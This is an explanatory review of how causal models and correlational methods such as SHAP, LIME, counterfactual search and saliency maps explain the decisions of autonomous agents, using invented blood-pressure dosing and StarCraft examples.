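# Why, what-if and recourse explanations for autonomous agents: what causal models add to correlational methods

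## Agents, causal models and the three questions people ask

An autonomous agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Researchers build such agents to drive cars, run telecommunications networks and recommend medical treatment. People who work with these agents or are affected by their decisions ask for explanations. Many explanation methods use only the agent's inputs and outputs, or patterns in past data. Others use a causal model, a mathematical description of what affects what, which also covers situations that never occurred.

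An agent that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug might receive the patient's latest reading, age and earlier prescriptions at each visit. The dose it recommends then affects the reading it receives at the next visit. A doctor who sees the agent recommend 10 units might ask why it chose that dose, what would happen with a higher one, and what would have to change for the agent to recommend a different one.

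A why-explanation gives the causes of an action, or the causal chain from the action to the agent's goal. A what-if explanation states what the agent or its world would have done if something had been different. Recourse is the least demanding action that would turn an unfavourable outcome into a favourable one. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, mention a patient whom a system turns down for surgery because of the risk of complications. The patient might change diet and habits and then seek treatment again.

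Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, similarly sort explanations by the question each one answers: what or why, why not or what if, and how to get a better outcome. Few of the methods in their overview of largely symbolic AI yet offered guidance on the last of these. Their "how" also covers modifying the system itself, whereas recourse changes only the case the agent is deciding.

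### The agent and its policy

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. A simple policy could be a table that lists a dose for each combination of reading and age. In many current agents, the policy is a neural network, which nobody can read like a table.

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), sets out its parts. It has a set of states (here, the information the agent receives about a patient at one visit) and a set of actions (the doses on offer). A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to taking an action in a state, for example a high one when pressure comes into the healthy range and a lower one when side effects appear. The process also has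 a distribution over starting states and a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so anything in the patient's past that still matters must appear in the state.

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to find a policy for such a task. The agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over the whole course of treatment, so it may recommend a dose whose benefit appears several visits later.

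The transition function already has some causal content, since it gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. But it treats the state as a single block, so it doesn't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of the patient's age. It also gives probabilities for patients in a given state, and these aren't enough to determine what a different dose would have done for one patient last month.

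As Deng and colleagues point out, an agent that acts in its environment can sometimes estimate the effects of its actions directly. But an agent that learns from old medical records has only the choices that past doctors made, and those choices may have depended on things the records lack, such as a patient's socioeconomic status. A factor like this, which influences both the treatment and the outcome, is called a confounder.

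### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) makes the missing detail explicit. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- a set V of variables that the model accounts for;
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and its background factors;
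- a probability distribution over U.

Each variable in V follows a rule v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of its direct causes (the "parents") and u for the background factors. The rule uses an arrow because, unlike an ordinary equation, it cannot be rearranged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, writes in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019) that a few decades ago scientists had no way to write down the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

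An invented model of the blood-pressure clinic needs two equations and one background factor, severity, which stands for how high the patient's pressure tends to run for reasons other than the drug:

dose ← 7.5 + severity / 4

pressure ← 150 − 2 × dose + severity

The dose equation describes how the clinic's doctors prescribe the drug. They judge severity by examining the patient and give sicker patients more. The pressure equation describes the body, where each extra unit of the drug lowers pressure by 2 points.

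The causal graph of a model has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In this example, with the background factor included, arrows run from severity to both dose and pressure, and from dose to pressure. A graph contains less information than the equations, so it is easier to obtain. It shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly, or whether an increase in one raises or lowers the other. Bareinboim and colleagues regard a fully specified SCM as out of reach in most practical settings, and nearly all causal inference works from partial knowledge, often a graph together with data.

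An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It replaces that variable's equation in the model with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill on which the knob sets the gas level, the gas feeds the flame and the flame cooks the meat. If someone forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay where they were, because changes spread from causes to effects and not back. A randomised trial of a hypertension drug is an attempt at such an intervention, since a coin flip decides who takes the drug and factors such as education or health insurance no longer influence the choice.

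### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, written P(y | x). Intervention concerns what happens if we do something, written P(y | do(x)). A counterfactual concerns what would have happened under a different action, given what did happen. It is written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′.

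The clinic example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the clinic treats equal numbers of patients at three levels of severity, and its records include doses and readings but not severity.

| Severity (not in the records) | Dose given | Pressure recorded | Pressure under do(dose = 10) | Pressure under do(dose = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| 30 | 15 | 150 | 160 | 140 |
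| 50 | 20 | 160 | 180 | 160 |
| Average | 15 | 150 | 160 | 140 |

The drug lowers pressure by 2 points per unit of dose. In the records, however, pressure rises by 2 points with each extra unit, which makes the drug look harmful. This happens entirely because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Patients who received 20 units have a pressure of 160 in the records, but if the clinic gave everyone 20 units, the average would be 140.

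One patient from the first row received 10 units and has a pressure of 140. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for working out what the reading would have been on 15 units.

1. Abduction: use the evidence to work out the background factors. Since 140 = 150 − 2 × 10 + severity, this patient's severity is 10.
2. Action: replace the equation for dose with dose ← 15.
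3. Prediction: solve the altered model with the severity from the abduction step. Pressure is 150 − 30 + 10 = 130.

The result is a structural counterfactual, a claim about this particular case with its background factors unchanged. In larger models, the evidence rarely determines these factors exactly, so abduction usually yields a probability distribution over them, and the prediction is also a probability.

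A doctor who asks what a higher dose would have done for a patient wants to know what would have happened if only the dose had changed. This clinic gives 15 units to patients with severity 30, but inferring that a patient on 15 would have been sicker, with a reading of 150, doesn't answer the doctor's question, because it reasons backwards from the dose to its causes. Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they hold fixed that Kennedy died. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", because to judge it they go back in history, change one event and let the rest follow. The doctor's question requires this second kind of reasoning, and the records alone don't show what would have happened.

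In the clinic, the association makes a useful drug look harmful. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, it makes a drug look useful that would be harmful if given to everyone. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with hypertension, who in that population all have a natural resistance to the disease that makes the drug work for them. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone received the drug, 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody did. Counterfactuals show that the doctors chose well, which neither comparison does. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died with it.

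More data of the same kind would not close these gaps. The clinic's records are consistent with the drug lowering pressure and sicker patients receiving more of it. They are equally consistent with the drug raising pressure by 2 points per unit, with severity playing no part. Experiments would distinguish these two explanations, but they can't distinguish every pair of explanations. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trial in which half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing and each patient has a 50% chance of recovery. In another, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Every trial would give the same figures in both worlds. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first world and survived without it in the second, so who is to blame for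 the death depends on which world is real.

Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem generalizes this point. For almost every SCM, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level unsettled. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The theorem still allows some counterfactuals to be answered. With added assumptions, such as a causal graph, particular questions can become identifiable, meaning that the answer is the same in every model consistent with the data and the assumptions. The blood-pressure example is an easy case because it is linear. As Pearl notes, in linear systems an experiment that reveals the average effect is also enough to estimate the expected outcome for a particular case. A trial would give the figure of 2 points per unit, which could be combined with the patient's own reading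 to estimate that patient's outcome. But in the equation every patient responds to the drug in the same way, which trial averages cannot confirm.

The doctor's questions do not map one-to-one onto the levels. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the social sciences know about explanation, assigns why-questions to counterfactual reasoning, because answering them means undoing events and simulating others in their place. It assigns both what-if and how-questions to intervention. But the doctor's what-if question concerns an intervention only if it is about next week's prescriptions for patients in general; if it is about last month's dose for one patient whose reading is on file, it is a counterfactual. Recourse falls between the two, because it concerns a future attempt by a particular person with a known history. Plečko and colleagues observe that the background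 factors may have changed by then, just as a student who retakes an exam may have slept better the second time.

### The decision rule and the world it acts in

"Why 10 units?" is ambiguous in another way, which causes more confusion than the choice of level. The doctor may be asking about the policy, meaning which entries in the patient's file led the software to produce 10, or about the patient, meaning what 10 units will do and why that effect is desirable.

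In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of an object from the corresponding inputs to the algorithm. The two normally match, but a person can change an input without changing the true feature. If a nurse mistypes a blood pressure reading of 160 as 140, the agent may recommend a lower dose, but the patient's blood pressure does not change. Within the software, the inputs cause the output, and no other causal knowledge is needed to study the effect of changing them. Janzing and colleagues can therefore remain agnostic about how the true features affect one another.

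An SCM can contain both objects. When the agent takes over from the clinic's doctors, its policy replaces the equation for dose, while the equation for pressure, which describes the world, stays the same. The developers have the dose equation and can run it on any input, but researchers have to infer the pressure equation from data and medical knowledge. The pressure equation may matter little for a system that makes one prediction and stops. But an agent's recommendation changes the patient it will see at the next visit, so a full answer to the doctor often involves both equations.

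"Correlational" here describes any method that explains an agent without a model of how things in its world affect one another, whether the method uses patterns in past data or the policy's inputs and outputs. The label is not a criticism. Changing one input and rerunning the policy is a real intervention on the software and can reveal exactly what the policy depends on, but it doesn't show what would happen to the patient. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives an example of where patterns in data fall short. A weather model produces a forecast and a television presenter reads it out. Their forecasts always match, so both predict tomorrow's weather equally well, even though only the model can produce a forecast. Someone who has only the matching forecasts has no grounds for crediting one over the other.

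Researchers disagree about what an explanation of an agent must include. Some think it is enough to explain the decision rule, for instance by feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output. Others think people also need a causal model of the world in which the agent acts, because they so often ask about consequences. A third group does without such a model and relies on replay, which means running the agent again from a recorded point with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes.

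## The case for explaining the decision rule alone

An auditor of an automated system often wants to know only what the system does with its inputs. For example, the auditor may want to check whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's diagnosis, or whether a model's prediction of a law student's grades changes when only the student's race does. In both cases the auditor can alter the input, run the model again and compare the outputs, without any theory of lung disease or education.

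In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) defend explaining the decision rule alone on behalf of people affected by automated decisions. They compare a system's output to a belief, which can be explained whether or not it is true. Suppose a man trusts a colleague because she is a Capricorn. He would trust her less if she had a different star sign, and this explains his trust even though star signs have no effect on character.

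Wachter and her co-authors also have practical reasons for explaining the decision rule alone. An accurate causal model of how a patient's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another is very hard to build, and harder still to explain to the public. People also use explanations to look for mistakes in their records, and a mistake in one entry doesn't normally alter the others. Wachter and her co-authors accept that experts, such as doctors deciding which treatment will move a patient out of a risk group, may need a causal model.

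### Scoring the inputs

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple one near the case being explained. It creates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear equation to the results, with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients serve as the scores. For the blood-pressure agent, LIME might show that for patients similar to a particular one, each extra point of pressure adds 0.2 units to the recommended dose, while age makes almost no difference. The equation could be wrong for a very different patient.

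SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, compares the case with an average instead. If the agent recommends 12 units on average and 10 for this patient, SHAP divides the difference of −2 among the inputs. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among cooperating players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

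Here φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when i joins S. The score φᵢ is therefore the change from revealing input i, averaged over all orders of revealing the inputs.

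*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value formula with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can. Whichever party joins a coalition second gives it a majority, and each party is second in a third of the possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

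Shapley proved that no other formula meets all four of these conditions. The scores add up to the whole difference. Players who always contribute equally get equal scores, and a player who never contributes gets zero. If two games are combined, the scores combine in the same way. These guarantees explain much of SHAP's appeal, but they all concern the function v. A model normally needs all its inputs to produce an output, so somebody has to decide what v should be when some inputs are missing.

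### Finding the nearest different decision

Wachter and her co-authors prefer to explain a decision by giving an alternative. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for the altered input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises large changes to the input. In practice, the search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to fit the data. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, so the same software can do both.

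The result depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and her co-authors recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. A change of a given size then counts for less if the input varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences also favours solutions that change only a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

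They tried this on a small neural network that predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search proposed lowering one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6. With the recommended distance, it left earlier grades alone, changing only the exam score for the three white students but both the exam score and race for the two black students. One of the black students would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. An auditor would learn from this that the network's predictions depend on race. But a search that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant.

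Nearest counterfactuals can also miss causes within the decision rule. For example, an agent's rule might be to lower the dose if a patient has kidney disease or is over 80. If a patient is 85 and has kidney disease, changing either fact alone would not change the dose, so the nearest counterfactual changes both and doesn't show that each was enough by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) notes that counterfactual explanations generally miss such cases of overdetermination, and that Shapley scores measure contributions but don't identify individual causes.

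### Which of these methods are correlational?

A model with two inputs shows how much depends on the treatment of missing inputs. Its output is the first input, f = x1. In the data, x1 and x2 are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

| Method of filling in the missing input | Expected output if only x1 is known | Expected output if only x2 is known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
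|---|---|---|---|---|
| From its conditional distribution | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independently of the known input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causally, if x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causally, if x2 causes x1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional filling uses what the known input implies about the missing one. Someone who learns that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is also 1, and hence that the output is 1. x2 raises the expected output by 0.5 in the ordering where it comes first and by 0 in the other, for an average of 0.25. It therefore gets half the credit, even though the model never uses it. This version is correlational in the strict sense, since it measures how much an observer learns about the output by learning the input.

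Independent filling draws the missing input from its usual values, regardless of the known input. Knowing x2 then doesn't change the expected output, so x1 gets all the credit. Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP in terms of conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right method, and wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP by bringing it closer to the conditional version. Independent filling is an intervention on the program because it sets some inputs and leaves the rest to vary as usual.

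This is the best reply to the charge that such methods are merely correlational. It also applies to LIME and to nearest counterfactuals, since both run the model on altered inputs. But independent filling can produce combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0) in this example. Beechey and colleagues consider a policy's response to an impossible situation uninterpretable and therefore prefer conditional filling. They add that the zero score for unused inputs matters less than it seems, since neural networks tend to make some use of every input. An auditor may still need those odd combinations, because a clerk's typing error can produce one and because the auditor can find out whether the rule itself uses race only by separating race from everything that goes with it. If the concern is that the rule uses a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, conditional filling is more informative.

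*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies the intervention to the world instead of the program. Its method sets a feature to its value and lets the other features respond before the model runs. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature (x1) and ignores the season (x2). Season affects the prediction because it causes temperature, so it receives a credit of 0.25 for this indirect effect. Temperature also receives 0.25, for its direct effect. If a model instead predicts hotel bookings from the season (x1) and ignores temperature (x2), temperature receives no credit, because warming a winter day doesn't change the season.

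Heskes and colleagues argue that people expect explanations of this kind. They describe two days of 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. When missing features are filled in independently, both days get the same explanation for the predicted rentals, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. A variant of their method gives the root cause full credit for its indirect effects. They acknowledge that the choice between variants may depend on context.

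A drawback of causal scores is that they can't be worked out from the model and data alone. In the last two rows of the table, the model and data are identical and only the direction of causation differs, yet the scores change. An auditor who wants to know what the program does can reasonably ignore the direction of causation, but someone who wants to know why it predicts more rentals in summer has to consider it.

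### Limits on what attribution can reveal

Attribution scores can mislead even as descriptions of a program. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's contribution. SHAP with independent filling has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a comparison case to the real one.

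The problem appears even in a model with a single input. Completeness requires that input's score to equal f(x) minus the average of f. If a policy based only on blood pressure gives this patient 12 units and gives 12 on average, the score for blood pressure is zero. The dose might still rise steeply with pressure at this point, or fall, or stay flat. Any score is compatible with any behaviour near this patient, because changing the doses for patients with very different blood pressures changes the average, and therefore the score, without changing the policy near this patient.

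Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this to many inputs. A user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near a case, such as whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models in question. The theorem states that

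specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user would do as well by tossing a coin as by using the scores. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that some comparison cases lie outside this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely within the neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and the scores do recover a linear model's behaviour.

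To check whether the worst-case theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These findings bear on real decisions. In one cancer-trial study they cite, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results, an inference that is not generally valid.

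The theorem doesn't cover the conditional scores in the table above because they aren't linear in this sense. They give x2 a score of 0.25 for a model to which it contributes nothing. The same is true of causal scores when x2 causes x1. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make either kind of score reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result, in which scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated. Scoring whole groups of inputs can avoid that failure.

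Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, one could test whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels shifts the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the test would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The method still supports explaining the decision rule alone, because it needs only the model. The results count against summarising a model's behaviour in one number per input.

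### Saliency maps and untested stories

Researchers first applied these ideas to agents mostly in video games, where the input is an image. A saliency map colours each part of the screen by how strongly the policy's output depends on it. Some methods compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Others blur a small region or paint over an object and measure how much the output changes.

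In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlight the area around such a gap, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this claim with a version of the game they could rearrange. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the highlighted area should have followed the gap when they shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlighting grew fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.

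The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score displayed on the screen, as if the agent used it as a guide. When the researchers froze the displayed score, reset it or made it count down, the agent collected less reward, by amounts that varied with the change. The maps hardly changed, so they didn't show which alterations would harm the agent's play. The maps also seemed to show the agent tracking enemies that came close, but moving the enemies nearer or farther away barely changed how brightly the maps highlighted them.

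Atrey and colleagues also reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps. In 11 papers they found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Their own tests cover two games and one type of agent, so they can't establish how often such explanations are wrong, but they do show that a plausible explanation can fail when tested. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

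The researchers exposed the errors by changing the game itself rather than the pixels. Moving the bricks produces a screen the agent could really meet, whereas blurring the ball produces one the game would never display, and the network's response to it may have nothing to do with normal play. This did not require a causal model, but it did require a simulator that kept the altered scene consistent, so the researchers were already relying on more than the policy.

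### Shapley scores for agents

Beechey and colleagues give Shapley scores for agents a firmer basis by separating three things to explain: behaviour (what the agent does), outcome (how much reward it goes on to collect) and prediction (how much reward someone would predict for it). In their example, a self-driving car passes two junctions, each with a sign giving the direction and distance to its destination. The car follows only the directions, turning right at the first junction and left at the second.

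Explaining the right turn is similar to the two-input example. An observer can tell from the distance on the sign which junction the car has reached and therefore where it will turn. Conditional filling assigns 0.25 each to direction and distance, although the car never uses the distance.

The outcome scores are different. At the first junction, both roads reach the destination after equal distances, so the sign affects the car's behaviour but not its reward, and neither input receives any credit. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The expected reward is 9 if the car can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess, and each input receives 2.5. Calculating these scores requires knowing, or finding out by simulation, where each road leads, which the policy alone doesn't show.

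*BXRL* (2026) applies the same method to other measures of what an agent does, so a developer could ask which inputs contribute most to a particular habit. But all these scores take a lot of computation, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each additional input. Beechey and colleagues reached the practical limit of exact calculation with Minesweeper on a 16-square board, which has about 175,000 possible states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) therefore train one neural network to estimate what the policy would do with some inputs hidden, and another to produce the scores for any state directly. They prove that the scores are exact for the states the agent visits if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution.

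*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only images and choose among many actions. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and SHAP then scores each number's contribution to the agent's choices. *ReShap* also records the agent's actions over 1,000 games and fits simpler models to imitate it. Decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, generally imitated the agents better than linear or logistic regression. A reader can follow such a tree step by step, but it only approximates the policy, and its tests refer to the 16 numbers instead of to objects in the game, such as ghosts or walls.

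One of the agents, trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, always took the same action, and the scores for its inputs were close to zero. The formula divides the difference between an action and the agent's average behaviour among the inputs, so there is nothing to divide when the behaviour never varies. A person asking why the agent always goes left would get no answer from these scores.

### Beyond a single decision

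An explanation of the policy doesn't cover how its inputs affect one another. If a patient loses weight, blood pressure usually falls too. Running the policy with the lower weight and the old blood pressure shows correctly how it responds to those inputs, but the patient may never have that combination. For the same reason, a nearest counterfactual can describe the rule accurately and still be poor advice.

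The policy also contains no information about the effects of its actions. When the blood-pressure agent recommends 10 units, scores for today's inputs may give most of the credit to today's reading. But the agent's dose at the last visit helped produce that reading, and the scores don't show that effect. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing the credit for an outcome among the actions in a recorded sequence. It replaces some actions with alternatives and estimates how the outcome would have differed. For the blood-pressure agent, that would mean estimating how this patient would have responded to doses the agent never gave, which depends on the patient's body and not on the policy.

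## Why the agent acted: causal chains from action to goal

When the doctor asks "Why 10 units?", the doctor may be asking what led to the dose, or through what chain of effects it should help the patient and earn the agent its reward. Researchers have used causal models to answer both questions, starting from a definition of what it means for one event to cause another.

### Causes of a single event

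Actual causation concerns particular cases, as in "your smoking caused your cancer", rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about their own case, and that a list of feature scores doesn't explain it.

The simplest way to identify an actual cause is the but-for test, which a fact passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test misses a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Her throw was clearly the cause, but without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

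Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition in 2005 that handles this case. In Halpern's later, simpler version, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The facts and the outcome all occurred.
2. Some change to the facts would have prevented the outcome, perhaps only if certain other variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets both of these conditions.

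A model of the bottle needs these equations:

Suzy hits ← Suzy throws

Billy hits ← Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

bottle shatters ← Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because the bottle would shatter without it no matter which other variables keep their actual values. Holding Billy's miss fixed creates an odd scenario in which a perfect throw misses although nothing gets in its way, but it isolates the route by which Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

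The choice of definition can change which facts count as causes of an agent's action. For the 85-year-old patient with kidney disease, age and illness are each enough to make the policy lower the dose. In Halpern's simplified version, the two facts together are the cause, and neither is a cause by itself. In the 2005 version, which also lets other variables take values they did not actually have, each fact is a cause by itself. For example, if the patient were 70, kidney disease would determine whether the policy lowered the dose.

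*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adopts Halpern and Pearl's view that an explanation consists of the causes a listener does not already know. Suppose an agent lowers a dose because a patient has weak kidneys and takes a second drug, and neither alone would have been enough. A doctor who prescribed the second drug needs to hear only about the kidneys.

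### The cost of the search

Finding every actual cause of an event can take a very long time. Each variable that influences the event can be part of the candidate cause, be held at its actual value, or respond freely, so 14 variables allow 3¹⁴ combinations, or about 4.8 million. Reyd and colleagues note that even deciding whether one candidate is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

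Earlier exact methods found only a single smallest cause, and only in models with binary variables. Woydt and colleagues published the first algorithm that provably lists all the actual causes of an event and nothing else. It works backwards through the model's equations from the outcomes that did not happen to find which combinations of values could have produced them. It can then check each candidate cause against these combinations without trying every alternative value. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, and they tested it on models with at most 15 variables.

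Reyd and colleagues accept approximate results for speed. Their algorithm tries small changes, keeps the most promising ones and adds further changes to those. Keeping more at each step makes the search slower but usually more accurate. The algorithm can use a simulator in place of equations, and it allows for randomness. They tested it on an invented security breach in which several attackers try to obtain a computer's master key. With five attackers and nearly 60 variables, a version that uses the causal graph to divide up the problem found almost all the right causes. However, someone has to design a way to score how promising a change is for each new problem.

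Both algorithms start from a model or simulator with a modest number of meaningful variables. For a policy that takes thousands of pixels as input, somebody has to build one.

### From an action to its reward

Madumal and colleagues work with model-free agents, which learn what to do without learning how their environment works. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines or attack the opponent. Nine variables describe the state of the game.

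The agent has no model of the game, so the researchers build a separate one, which they call an action influence model. They first draw a causal graph by hand. Each arrow is labelled with an action, because which variables affect which others depends on what the agent does. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that influences it.

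At each step of the agent's training, the researchers store the state, the action, the reward and the next state. They then use regression to fit each equation to the steps in which the agent took the corresponding action. For example, a step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The equations are approximate, but they only need to be good enough for explanation. Madumal and colleagues also argue that people can specify the direction of the arrows much more easily than the full workings of an environment.

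To answer a why-question, the method starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no outgoing arrows, which represent the reward. When the agent builds a supply depot, the chain is

supply depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The complete explanation lists every variable in the chain with its current value. Because long chains could overwhelm people, Madumal and colleagues define a shorter, "minimally complete" explanation. It contains the variable that the action changes first, the variables immediately before the reward, and the reward itself. The depot chain is already that short. An invented chain for the blood-pressure agent is longer:

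fluid in the body → blood pressure → strain on the arteries → strokes avoided

The minimally complete explanation of a dose would mention fluid, arterial strain and strokes but leave out blood pressure, which the doctor may care about most. The rule selects variables only by their position in the chain, regardless of what the listener already knows.

### Why a depot and not barracks

People often want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. For example, the agent in the game builds a supply depot, and an observer asks why it didn't build barracks. To answer, the method compares the current state with one in which, according to the model, barracks would be the best choice.

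| Variable | Current state | State in which barracks would be the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Depots and barracks both contribute to a larger army and a defeated opponent, so the two chains differ only at the start. The two states differ only in the number of depots, since the agent has one and the model's optimal number at this point is three. A template turns this difference into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

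The last column describes the conditions under which barracks would have been the right choice, so this comparison is not a structural counterfactual. If the agent had built barracks at that moment, it would have had three barracks and still only one depot. The comparison may satisfy an observer who wonders when the agent will build barracks, but it doesn't show how the game would have gone if the agent had built them sooner.

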